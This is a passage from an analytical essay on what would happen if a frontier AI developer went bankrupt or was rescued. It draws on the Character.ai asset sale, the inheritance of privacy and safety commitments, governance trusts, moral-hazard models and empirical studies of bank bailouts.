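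Companies usually sign up an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. Character.ai's stalking horse was Disney, which offered $20 million, mainly for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. About 40 attorneys general objected to the bidding rules, but the judge allowed a $700,000 fee for Disney and a requirement that any rival offer at least $21.7 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*.

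A company called Smirks and Pangs opened the bidding for the app, the models and the user accounts by offering to pay $10 million and take on some of Character.ai's liabilities. It won the auction on 1 December, 50 days after the filing. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The judge has not yet approved either sale and will consider both on 7 and 8 December.

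A judge can prefer a lower bid, for instance because it is more likely to go through, but public safety is not one of the usual reasons. The managers have a duty to raise as much as they reasonably can for creditors. That duty could make selling model weights more dangerous, because a company can sell the same file more than once. If one bidder would pay $10 billion for exclusive control and four others would pay $3 billion each for a copy, selling four copies brings in $2 billion more, but four organisations then have to guard the weights instead of one.

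Other laws limit who can buy. A bankruptcy court cannot waive export controls, and the government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that the government would demand a licence before frontier weights went to a foreign buyer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign takeovers, and the president can block them. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese group Wanxiang won most of the business at auction for $257 million. The committee cleared the purchase in January 2013, after A123 sold its military business to an American firm. A full review can take 105 days, about twice as long as Character.ai needed to reach its auction, so a developer short of cash might accept a lower American bid.

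These laws do little to stop an American buyer with poor security. Competition authorities could object if the buyer were a rival such as Google, but they might allow the deal under the failing-firm defence.

How a developer trained its model could also obstruct a sale. The attorneys general asked the judge in the Character.ai case to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models. In one, from 2022, WW International had to destroy any models it had built with personal information collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme.

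Copyright is another risk for buyers. A court can protect a buyer from claims over what the seller did, but the law firm Spencer Fane warns that this protection may not cover the buyer's own later use of a model trained on unlicensed text. Bidders who take the warning seriously will offer less.

### Whether a buyer inherits promises

Users may have told a chatbot things they would tell no one else. If a company wants to sell personal data in a way its privacy policy did not allow, the court can appoint a privacy ombudsman, who reports on the risks but cannot veto the sale. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for one in the Character.ai case. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the chatbot told users their conversations would stay private.

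The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November is the best evidence so far on whether promises pass to a buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.ai's assurances about consent and age checks expire when the sale closes. The buyer accepts no privacy or safety rules after that. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that an earlier draft left out all nine conditions the attorneys general wanted.

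Oregon objects that the buyer in Character.ai's asset sale would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The sale covers more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million whose users registered as minors (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*). Character.ai has since said that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. It also says that the buyer is committed to its existing safety standards, but users could not enforce that assurance unless the court order or the final contract made it binding.

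Other sellers have protected users better. After the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it required bidders to comply with its privacy policy. The winner, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, agreed to do so and to add further protections.

Safety commitments have weaker legal protection than privacy policies because no ombudsman reports on them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describe how each company will test for dangerous capabilities and guard against them, but the companies wrote these documents and can change them. Under ordinary principles, someone who bought the weights would not be bound by such a policy without agreeing to it. A developer could copy 23andMe and require bidders to accept its safety policy, though it would probably receive lower offers. No court has ruled on such a condition.

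Statutory duties are harder to escape in bankruptcy. A bankrupt developer must still obey safety laws, and regulators can enforce them despite the stay, although they may have to wait to collect fines. A buyer, however, might fall outside some of these laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a buyer that only runs the purchased weights may not qualify.

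### Staff and security during the case

Although a court can hold creditors back, it cannot stop employees from leaving. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within three days to leave for Microsoft. Bankruptcy could drive employees away on a similar scale, because AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably become worthless. The Bankruptcy Code gives priority to only $17,150 of unpaid wages per person and tightly restricts retention bonuses for executives. A judge can approve bonuses for other staff, but rivals can make them offers immediately.

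Key people may leave long before the filing. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes how Google hired Character.ai's founders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal. The two winning bids in December 2026 came to about $52 million, or 2% of that amount. The lawsuits and two more years of competition also lowered the price, so the founders' departure explains only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests how little may be left for creditors once the most valuable staff have gone.

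Safety researchers bring in little revenue, so managers under pressure from lenders might dismiss them early. Losing security staff would be more dangerous in the short term, because someone has to protect the model weights while bidders inspect the business. Copying the weights without permission would violate trade-secret law and the automatic stay. A judge could punish the thief but could not be sure of recovering every copy.

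### Who gets paid and who takes control

Suppose the imaginary developer keeps enough staff to reorganise and emerges as a business worth $60 billion. The court would divide that value roughly as follows.

| Claim | Owed | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Loan made during the bankruptcy | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Secured lenders | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Legal costs, taxes and priority wages | $5 billion | $5 billion |
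| Bondholders ($25 billion) and the cloud company ($75 billion) | $100 billion | $25 billion |
| Shareholders | Whatever remains | Nothing |

The bondholders and the cloud company get 25 cents on the dollar. If the lease cap applied and cut the cloud company's claim to $22.5 billion, they would get about 53 cents. People harmed by an accident and authors suing over copied books would normally be unsecured creditors too, and would share the same $25 billion. Shareholders would receive something only if the business were worth more than $135 billion, or $82.5 billion with the cap.

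Reorganisation would also put the developers' governance at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of its board. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Filing for bankruptcy would not by itself end these arrangements, and courts have often let shareholders keep electing directors during a case, though less readily when the company is clearly insolvent. But the directors would owe duties to creditors, and there is little law on how much money they could give up for a public purpose.

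The arrangements would probably not outlast the bankruptcy. If Anthropic sold its weights, the trust would keep its votes in a company that no longer had a model. If creditors took over Anthropic through a reorganisation plan, the plan would usually cancel the old shares and replace the company's charter. The creditors could keep the trust, but nothing in the Code would clearly require them to. The Code does require the choice of new directors to be consistent with "public policy". The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated safety terms with OpenAI during its 2025 restructuring, might argue that this protects those terms, though the argument is untested.

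The trust and the foundation would have the most influence before a bankruptcy filing. The directors they choose would decide when to file, whose emergency loan to accept, and whether to propose bidding rules that cover safety as well as price.

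## How the prospect of rescue changes a firm's choices

When owners decide what to build and lenders set the terms of their loans, they consider what they would lose if the firm failed. If they expect the government to bear part of that loss, they may choose differently, even if the firm never needs a rescue. Whether they take more risk depends largely on whether a rescue would benefit the lenders, the owners or the managers.

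### A guarantee for lenders

Suppose a firm has no money of its own and must borrow 80 at zero interest. It can choose a safe project, which pays 100, or a risky one, which has an even chance of paying 150 or 30. The risky project pays 90 on average, so it is worse for owners and lenders combined.

If lenders can see which project the firm chooses, they ask for 80 back on the safe one, and the owners keep 20. On the risky project they ask for 130, because they receive that only half the time and 30 the other half, which averages 80. The owners then keep 20 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 10, so they choose the safe project.

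If the government guarantees the loan, lenders ask for 80 whatever the firm does. The owners keep 70 if the risky project succeeds and nothing if it fails, so they expect 35 on average and choose it. Taxpayers pay 50 when the project fails, or 25 on average. Of that, 15 goes to the owners as extra profit, and the other 10 is lost because the firm chose the worse project.

In this example, the government pays only the lenders, and the owners still lose the firm when the gamble fails. But the owners have already benefited from cheaper credit, so wiping out shareholders during a rescue does not prevent this kind of moral hazard.

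A guarantee that cost more for riskier projects would not encourage gambling in the same way. If the government charged the owners 50 after a successful gamble and nothing for the safe project, they would expect only 10 from gambling and would again choose the safe project. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributes the moral hazard of American deposit insurance to its fixed rate, which gave banks no discount for taking less risk.

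The example also assumes that lenders would have restrained the firm if the government had stayed out, but often they can't. If lenders must set their terms before the owners choose a project, they know that the owners will gamble even if asked to repay only 80. They therefore ask for 130, which the safe project could never repay, and the firm gambles with or without a guarantee. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016) build their model of banks on this point in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*. A guarantee removes lenders' discipline only to the extent that lenders were adjusting their terms to what the bank actually did.

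### What owners have to lose

The firm in the example exists for one project, but most owners also hope for later profits. A firm's franchise value is the later profits its owners would lose if it failed. In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) write that a bank's franchise value can come from efficient management, protection from competitors, or long relationships with borrowers whom it knows better than other lenders do.

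Suppose the firm has a franchise value of 50, which its owners lose if the risky project fails. With guaranteed debt, they now expect 70 from the safe project (20 of profit plus the 50) and 60 from the risky one (35 of profit plus half of the 50), so they choose the safe one. Any franchise value above 30 is enough to make them do so, because an even chance of losing 30 costs them 15 on average, which equals the extra profit they expect from the risky project.

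A rescue that keeps the firm alive under the same owners reverses this result.

| Situation | Owners' average gain, safe project | Owners' average gain, risky project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, no franchise value | 20 | 10 | Safe |
| Guarantee, no franchise value | 20 | 35 | Risky |
| Guarantee, franchise value of 50 lost in failure | 70 | 60 | Safe |
| Guarantee, franchise value of 50 kept in a rescue | 70 | 85 | Risky |

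The owners gamble if they expect a rescue to let them keep more than 20 of the 50. The rescue changes their choice only if they gain from it. Cordella and colleagues find that such a gain always worsens incentives in their model, because it insures people against a risk they control. They recommend rescues that wipe out shareholders and replace senior managers.

Keeley used franchise value to explain why American banks became riskier in the 1980s after decades of relative calm under deposit insurance. He hypothesized that growing competition had reduced their future profits, so they held less capital and bought riskier assets. He tested this in a 1988 working paper, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Demsetz and colleagues studied data on more than 100 such companies from 1986 to 1994 and found that those with more franchise value held more capital and spread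 their loans more widely. Cautious banks may also build more valuable businesses, so causation could run partly the other way.

Competition can make firms more cautious. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition lowers banks' profit margins and brings them closer to failure, so they make safer loans. They still become more likely to fail, because the safer loans do not fully offset the lower margins.

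Owners have the least reason for caution when the firm is close to insolvency. If past losses had raised the debt in the example to 100, the safe project would leave the owners nothing, while the risky one would leave them 25 on average. They would prefer the risky project even if it had only one chance in ten of paying 150. Economists call this a gamble for resurrection. Demsetz and colleagues describe how American savings and loan associations lost capital and franchise value around 1980, then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Many failed, and taxpayers bailed out the insurance fund.

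Managers may want less risk than owners do, because a failure can cost them their jobs as well as their shares. Suppose the chief executive owns a tenth of the original firm, which has guaranteed debt and no franchise value, and values keeping the job at 4. The safe project is worth 6 to the chief executive (2 from the shares and 4 from the job), and the risky one is worth 5.5 (3.5 from the shares and, on average, 2 from the job). The chief executive therefore prefers the safe project, although the other owners prefer the risky one. If a rescue is sure to leave the chief executive in place, the risky project is worth 7.5 to the chief executive, who then prefers it too. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) argue in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* that managers' caution can offset the moral hazard of deposit insurance.

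### Rescues that make firms more careful

Some failures have little to do with a firm's choices. In *Bank Bailouts*, Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) study a central bank that commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain conditions, such as after a severe shock to the whole economy. The promise makes a bank's future more valuable, so its owners have more reason to protect that future. In their model, this "value effect" outweighs the moral hazard.

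In the worked example, suppose the firm earns 5 in each future year it survives, and an outside shock has a one-in-five chance of destroying it each year. It can expect four more profitable years, so its franchise value is 20, too little to stop the owners gambling with guaranteed debt. If the government promises a rescue after half of these shocks, the yearly chance of destruction falls to one in ten. The firm can then expect nine profitable years, and its franchise value rises to 45, which is enough to stop the owners gambling.

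A promise of rescue makes the owners' future more valuable only if they gain from the rescue. But they must gain only after bad luck and lose everything after a failed gamble. Officials would have to tell the two apart, and for an AI developer that could be very hard. If demand for AI fell sharply and OpenAI could not pay for the computing power it had reserved, the fall in demand might be bad luck, but OpenAI would have chosen how much to reserve.

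A similar argument applies when one firm's failure can cause others to fail. A bank gains little from making sound loans if other banks' failures will ruin it anyway. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, conclude that protection from such contagion can make banks more prudent, provided contagion is a serious danger and the rescue pays little to the banks' owners and managers.

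Cordella and colleagues also show that a guarantee can help even when the bank controls its own risk. In the earlier example of a firm with a franchise value of 50, suppose lenders must set their terms before the owners choose a project. If lenders expect the safe project and ask for 80, the owners prefer that project. If they expect a gamble and ask for 130, the safe project cannot repay them, so the owners gamble. Either expectation therefore proves correct. A guarantee prevents the second outcome by holding the repayment at 80.

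In the bank model, whether a guarantee makes the bank riskier or safer depends on the bank's chance of success and the share of its debt whose price responds to its choices. If the risk-free interest rate is zero, guaranteed lenders who provide 100 ask for 100 back. If the bank has a 61.5% chance of success, as in one of the paper's simulations, lenders without a guarantee need about 163 when it succeeds. Lenders who cannot observe the bank ask for 163 however careful it is, which leaves the owners less reason to work for success, while those who can observe it ask for less when it takes more care, which rewards the care. In this example, a guarantee makes the bank riskier if more than 38.5% of its debt responds to its choices, and safer if less than 38.5% does.

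This result holds only while the amount of debt is fixed. In the worked example, owners with guaranteed debt who put in 40 of their own money and borrowed the other 40 would choose the safe project, because they would expect 60 from it and 55 from the risky one. But after recovering their 40, they would gain only 20, whereas they would expect to gain 35 by borrowing the full 80 and choosing the risky project. When Cordella and colleagues let banks choose how much to borrow, a broader guarantee led to more debt and more risk across a wide range of simulations. They suggest that capital requirements, which force a bank's owners to provide some of its funding, can limit this effect. AI developers and the companies that finance their data centres face no such requirements, so the simulations with variable debt are more relevant to them than the fixed-debt result.

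### Why firms might choose to fail together

A government may be able to let one firm fail but feel obliged to act when many fail at once. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that expecting this gives each bank a reason to copy the others' investments. If only a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but if many fail, too few buyers remain and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of the failed banks.

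Suppose two firms each have an even chance of failing. If only one fails, the other firm's owners buy its business cheaply and gain 10. If both fail, a rescue leaves each firm's owners with 16. When the firms make unrelated bets, each has a one-in-four chance of surviving alone and a one-in-four chance of failing with the other, so its owners expect 6.5 from these two possibilities. When the firms make the same bet, they have an even chance of failing together, so each firm's owners expect 8. Making the same bet doesn't change either firm's chance of failing, but it doubles the chance that both fail, from 25% to 50%. If the rescue left the owners with less than 10, they would do better with unrelated bets.

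Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result from the kind of help governments give. A cut in interest rates supports every borrower, and much of its cost is the same however many firms are in trouble. If such support costs 25 and each failure would do damage of 10, the government will let two firms fail but will step in if three are in trouble.

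A firm deciding whether to hold cash for emergencies must guess what other firms will do. If they hold cash, a firm without any will fail alone and get no help. If they don't, the government will have to act, and a firm that held cash will have given up profit for nothing. In Farhi and Tirole's words, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Breaking up large firms would not solve this problem, because thirty small failures can do as much damage as three large ones.

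Copying other firms usually benefits a firm's owners or managers only if a rescue leaves them with something. A rescue of lenders alone could also encourage copying, if lenders offered better terms to firms that were likely to fail alongside others.

The American position on AI in November 2025 came close to the policy whose dangers these models describe. David Sacks ruled out a rescue of any one developer but treated a general reversal of AI investment as unacceptable. An investor who believed both statements would think a rescue more likely in a general crash, and so would rather lose money then than alone.

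Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have other reasons to make similar bets, since they use the same kinds of chips and sell to the same customers. A developer that outlived its rival could win millions of users, which may be worth more to its owners than what they would keep in a rescue. Neoclouds seem more likely to copy one another. They are smaller and more numerous, and Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive to copy others because nobody would rescue a small bank that failed alone.

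### The soft budget constraint

Moral hazard can also affect firms that never default. State-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year because their managers expected the state to cover the losses, so the managers had little reason to control costs or close failing projects. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint". *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) revisits the idea at length.

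A funder can end up continuing to fund a losing project without being corrupt or foolish. Suppose a project needs 50 to start and another 30 a year later to finish, and then pays 40. Nobody would knowingly spend 80 to receive 40. But once the first 50 is spent, a funder who adds 30 gets 40 back, and so ends up 10 better off than one who stops. Managers who foresee this can get the project started by understating its cost. They have a reason to do so only if they gain from keeping it going, through their pay, their status or the size of the organisation they run, but the owners need not gain anything.

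Private companies can also rescue a developer, and its suppliers already have some reason to do so. A cloud company that has invested in a developer and built data centres for it might provide more money to protect what it has spent. However, OpenAI's budget constraint does not look entirely soft, since investors were slow to commit to its latest funding round. A standing public backstop would soften it by offering money when investors hesitated. Governments also find it harder than private funders to stop paying, because they answer to voters who would lose jobs or services.

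### Who would gain from the rescue of an AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI have raised money mainly by selling shares. In the worked example, owners with guaranteed debt gamble only if the debt exceeds 50, so a guarantee would barely affect a firm that owed almost nothing. But long computing contracts that developers cannot cancel work much like debt, so a developer with few loans can still put large sums of other people's money at risk.

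Shareholders would take more risk if they expected to keep a stake after a rescue. Without that prospect, Anthropic's owners have a lot to lose. Demsetz and colleagues measure franchise value as the gap between a firm's market value and the cost of replacing its assets. Anthropic's franchise value is very large by that measure, because its shares are worth several times as much as its cash and equipment.

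Franchise value may not encourage caution in an AI developer as it does in a bank, though. A bank that lends carefully usually keeps its customers, but an AI developer that moves carefully may lose them to a rival with a better model, and much of its share price may reflect the hope that it will lead the field. If only a successful gamble preserved the franchise value of 50 in the example, the owners would expect 20 from the safe project and 60 from the risky one, so franchise value would encourage them to gamble.

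New investors can change their terms often, because a company that burns cash has to keep raising more. They can track revenue and costs, but they can see much less of how carefully a developer tests its models or guards the weights. Even if they could see this, they might not care enough about it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a firm has too little reason to prevent harm when it could never pay for all of it. A developer worth 100 that causes damage of 500 can lose only 100, and the victims bear the rest. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, lists the hope of a bailout, or "charity hazard", as a separate distortion that also limits what a firm can lose.

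Executives who expected to keep their jobs after a rescue would have less to fear from failure. The threat of being replaced might have a limited effect on founders who are sure they will succeed, and Trout considers such overconfidence common in young industries with many venture-backed companies.

Suppliers resemble the lenders in the worked example. If Google or Microsoft believed the government would honour a failed developer's contracts, it could promise more computing power without asking whether the developer could pay. Nvidia's guarantee of the lease payments on OpenAI's Ohio campus already gives the lenders there less reason to examine OpenAI's finances, but Nvidia has a reason to examine them itself because it would bear the loss. A government guarantor would have the same reason only if officials priced the risk and could refuse to take it.

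A guarantee would probably affect data-centre lenders most, because they supply so much of the money, as they did for Meta's Louisiana project. If a data centre costs 100 to build and has an even chance of being worth 130 or 60, investors using only their own money would turn it down, because it is worth only 95 on average. If they could borrow 90 interest-free with a government guarantee, they would put in 10 and expect 20 back, so they would build it, and the government would lose 15 on average. Companies would then build more data centres and compete for tenants, which would pass some of the benefit to the AI developer as lower rent. Even if a government let OpenAI fail, left its shareholders with nothing and paid only the data-centre lenders, the expectation of that payment would already have helped OpenAI expand.

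## What bank rescues did to risk-taking

Banks provide the best evidence on whether the prospect of rescue makes firms take more risk, because governments and industry funds have rescued many hundreds of them and regulators keep detailed records of how much banks lend and to whom. Most of the main studies find that protection led banks to take more risk, but a few find the opposite, and the circumstances in those cases matter for how a government might treat an AI developer.

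Comparing rescued banks with other banks can't show on its own whether rescues encourage risk-taking. If the rescued banks fail more often, the rescue may have made their bankers reckless, or the banks may have been in worse shape from the start. Economists call this a selection problem, because the reasons for rescuing a bank also affect how it fares later. The opposite bias is possible as well. In 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and turned away weak applicants, so the banks it helped tended to be healthier than those it refused.

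Researchers look for events that changed a bank's chances of being rescued without changing the bank itself, such as a local election or a ruling from outside the country.

### Banks that expected a rescue

*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011) covers 3,517 banks, nearly every bank in Germany, between 1995 and 2006. In an average year, about 8% were in distress, meaning regulators thought they would not survive without support. About three-quarters of the distressed banks received new capital, and healthier banks absorbed the rest. The capital came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, so the study concerns an industry backstop rather than a public one.

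Dam and Koetter first used distressed banks to estimate how a bank's accounts and location affected its chance of rescue. Location mattered for reasons that seemed to have little to do with any one bank's loans. For example, rescues were less likely around state elections and more likely in states that had recently rescued a larger share of their distressed banks. Dam and Koetter used these patterns to estimate the chance that each bank, including healthy ones, would be rescued if it got into trouble. They then checked whether banks with better prospects of rescue got into trouble more often than banks with similar accounts but worse prospects.

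A higher chance of rescue made banks more likely to fall into distress. In an earlier version of *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, an extra 10 percentage points on the chance of rescue added about 0.7 points to the chance of distress. Raising the chance of rescue from 38% to 89%, one standard deviation either side of the average, raised the chance of distress from 6.2% to 9.9%. The published version gives a slightly smaller rise, from 6.6% to 9.4%, or about three more distressed banks a year for every hundred.

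This method works only if the local factors affect risk solely through the prospect of rescue, and some of them might not. The full estimate uses differences between the associations that audit the banks, and a lenient association might both rescue banks readily and audit them loosely. Its members would then take more risk even if they never thought about rescues. But a simpler version that ignored differences between associations gave almost the same result, 0.6 points instead of 0.7, so lax auditing probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

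Dam and Koetter also studied how supervisors' actions against banks and their managers affected risk-taking. Supervisors sometimes blocked an appointment, limited a manager's responsibilities or installed an officer. These interventions weakened the link between expected rescue and risk, lowering the chance of distress by about 0.6 percentage points. Fines lowered it by about 0.45 points, although the estimate was too uncertain to rely on for many individual banks. Warnings, which supervisors used more often, had no measurable effect on moral hazard. When Dam and Koetter measured risk in other ways, fines usually still helped but interventions against managers did not, which makes the case for fines somewhat stronger.

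### Taking a guarantee away

German savings banks, which belong to local governments, long had a public guarantee on their debts. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantee because it broke EU subsidy rules. The order did not follow a banking crisis, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of bad times.

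Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, used the accounts of 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. They scored each customer's financial health from the customer's own accounts, so a savings bank could not improve the result by grading its loans more generously. After 2001, the average customer's score rose by 7.7%, which indicates a lower risk of default. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, or about €102,000. Customers also paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest, even though they were safer.

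Savings banks dropped some risky borrowers and became stricter about new borrowers. The average score rose by 0.49 among new borrowers and by 0.13 among existing ones. The banks that had lent to the riskiest borrowers under the guarantee changed most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged that lending.

All German banks might have become more cautious after 2001, so Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 banks that never had the guarantee. The table shows each group's averages. The loss cushion is the fall in annual profit that would use up a bank's capital, measured in standard deviations of that profit and converted here from logarithms.

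| Measure | Savings banks, before | Savings banks, after | Other banks, before | Other banks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss cushion | 24 | 40 | 71 | 37 |
| Variability of return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| Extra yield on bonds over government debt | 0.45% | 0.51% | 1.08% | 1.06% |

The first two rows compare the six years before the change with the six years after, and the bond yields cover only the 12 weeks on either side of the announcement. Savings banks became safer during a period that included a recession, while the other banks became riskier. Investors asked for slightly more interest on savings banks' bonds as soon as they heard the news, which suggests they had valued the guarantee.

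The comparison may overstate the effect, though. On the logarithmic scale, more than half of the relative improvement in the savings banks' cushion comes from the decline at other banks. Some of that decline may have happened because the savings banks turned away risky customers, who then borrowed from other banks. If so, part of the risk moved instead of disappearing.

The same decision seems to have had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, the large regional banks that handle wholesale and international business. Hainz and co-authors found that losing the guarantee deprived these banks of their high credit ratings and some of their franchise value. The banks then lent to riskier borrowers, especially where franchise value fell most. Because they could still issue guaranteed bonds until 2005, they had four years of cheap funding and less to lose, which are the conditions under which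 models of moral hazard predict gambling. A long transition can therefore be dangerous when it leaves the guarantee in place but reduces what the owners stand to lose.

The United States also tried to make rescues less likely with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make a failed bank's unsecured creditors bear its losses. Banks' leverage, the share of their assets that they fund with debt, fell by about 3 percentage points after 2010. Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, estimates that lower expectations of a bailout account for about 1.5 points of the fall and tighter regulation for 1.2 points.

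These figures depend heavily on Falasconi's model, because nobody can observe what bankers and lenders expected. The model estimates their expectations from the prices of default insurance and share options. In the model, lenders have lost some faith in a rescue if they charge banks more even though default looks less likely. The estimate is useful because studies that ignore changes in these expectations may overstate how much new capital rules made banks safer.

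### Banks that applied to TARP

Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, had an unusual advantage in studying TARP because they could see which banks had applied and been refused. They gathered records on 521 publicly traded banks, leaving out 17 of the largest because regulators had pressed some of them to take part. Of the 521 banks, 416 applied and the Treasury approved 329. Of those approved, 278 took the money and 51 turned it down.

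The approved banks did not lend noticeably more than similar unapproved banks, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the unapproved banks. They also put more money into risky securities and less into safe ones such as Treasury bonds. Their ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6% relative to the unapproved banks, but their default risk rose by 21.4%.

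A bank can look safer while becoming riskier because capital rules sort assets into broad classes. Under the rules at the time, a bank with $100 million of mortgages counted them as $50 million of risk, whether the borrowers were reliable or barely able to pay. It could replace safe mortgages with risky ones and report the same capital ratio. Most of the extra risk arose within classes like this, so it did not affect the ratio.

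To account for differences between approved and rejected banks, Duchin and Sosyura compared banks with similar accounts and controlled for the measures regulators used to judge applicants. They also used the fact that some banks happened to be in the district of a House finance committee member, which affected their chance of approval. Both methods gave similar results. But they acknowledge that the approved banks might have become even riskier without help.

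The most revealing evidence comes from the 51 banks that were approved for TARP money but turned it down. Their risk rose by about as much as that of approved banks that took it. Public money and TARP conditions can't explain this increase, because these banks had neither. But like the other approved banks, they had received a sign that the government thought them worth saving. The increase was also larger at big banks, which could more reasonably expect help again, and at banks with little capital, whose owners had less to lose.

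Rejection may also have changed how banks behaved. The share of risky mortgages rose at approved banks and fell at rejected ones, perhaps because the rejected banks realised that nobody would save them. If so, the measured gap between the two groups overstates the effect of approval alone, because it also includes the rejected banks' added caution.

In *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking*, Black and Hazelwood studied business loans instead of mortgages. They used a Federal Reserve survey of 81 banks, 37 of them in TARP, covering 187,761 loans made between late 2007 and August 2010. Each bank rated its own loans from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (already causing concern). Black and Hazelwood tracked each bank over time to keep lasting differences between banks from distorting the result, and compared TARP banks with others of similar size.

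At large TARP banks, the average risk rating on loans rose by 0.079 relative to other large banks. This was a modest increase, roughly equivalent to one loan in thirteen becoming one grade riskier. The interest rates these banks charged rose by more than half a percentage point. Their outstanding business loans fell relative to those of other large banks, so political pressure to lend more, which might have forced them to accept riskier customers, does not explain the result well.

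The rating fell by 0.087 at small TARP banks, but this is weak evidence that rescues can make banks more careful, because the sample included only seven such banks. When Black and Hazelwood compared each with its closest match outside the programme, the difference shrank to 0.008 and was no longer statistically significant.

Del Viva and colleagues studied the period from 1980 to 2014 and also found that bailouts encouraged rescued institutions to take risks, according to *Risky business*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade. The institutions' shares came to resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain. The long period makes it less likely that the TARP results came only from the unusual conditions of 2008 and 2009.

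### The effect on rivals

A bank that nobody would rescue may also take more risk because its competitors are protected. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, used credit ratings to judge which banks in the mostly rich OECD countries could expect government help, then measured how much of each bank's market belonged to protected competitors. Banks took much more risk when protected competitors held a larger share of their market. The protected banks showed no sign of taking extra risk unless the state owned them outright.

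*Banks without Parachutes* uses a model of competition for deposits to explain how a guarantee for one bank affects its rivals. Suppose two banks pay depositors 3% and lend at 5%, a margin of 2 points. A guarantee encourages one bank to expand, so it offers 4% to attract deposits. The unprotected bank has to match that rate, which halves its margin. Its owners then have less future profit to protect, so the bank is more willing to gamble.

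The finding that private protected banks took no extra risk is hard to reconcile with the TARP studies. It also conflicts with Dam and Koetter's finding of a stronger effect when they left out the publicly owned savings banks. One possible reason is that a credit rating shows whether investors expect a rescue, but gives little information about what the owners and managers would keep after one. Local German banks might also respond differently from large banks in other countries.

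The savings-bank results fit the exception for public ownership, but they are weak evidence against the argument about rivals. If protected savings banks had been pushing their competitors into risky lending, those competitors should have become safer after the guarantee ended, but they became riskier. The evidence is weak because the recession and the customers whom savings banks turned away may have hidden the benefit. Still, it is a reason not to assume that removing a guarantee would quickly reduce risk-taking in the rest of an industry.

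### When support came with less risk

Duchin and Sosyura report that Berger, Bouwman and colleagues found that capital support for German banks usually came with lower risk. This seems to contradict Dam and Koetter's study of German capital support, but Dam and Koetter measured what banks did when they thought help was likely, whereas Berger and colleagues measured what happened once help arrived. A bank may take risks because it expects a rescue and then become cautious when the rescuers start watching it.

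The German rescues also differed from TARP in form. American banks volunteered for TARP, and approval was a public sign of health. German regulators imposed support on the weakest 7% of banks and kept it confidential. Receiving support meant that a bank had failed to manage on its own and would now be closely supervised. Duchin and Sosyura think this difference helps explain why risk rose in the United States and fell in Germany.

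However, German bank support had little effect on risk during financial crises. Regulators are less willing to close a bank when many are in trouble, so a rescued bank has less reason to fear closure. Strict supervision may therefore do much less to restrain a firm when its whole industry is in trouble than when it fails alone.

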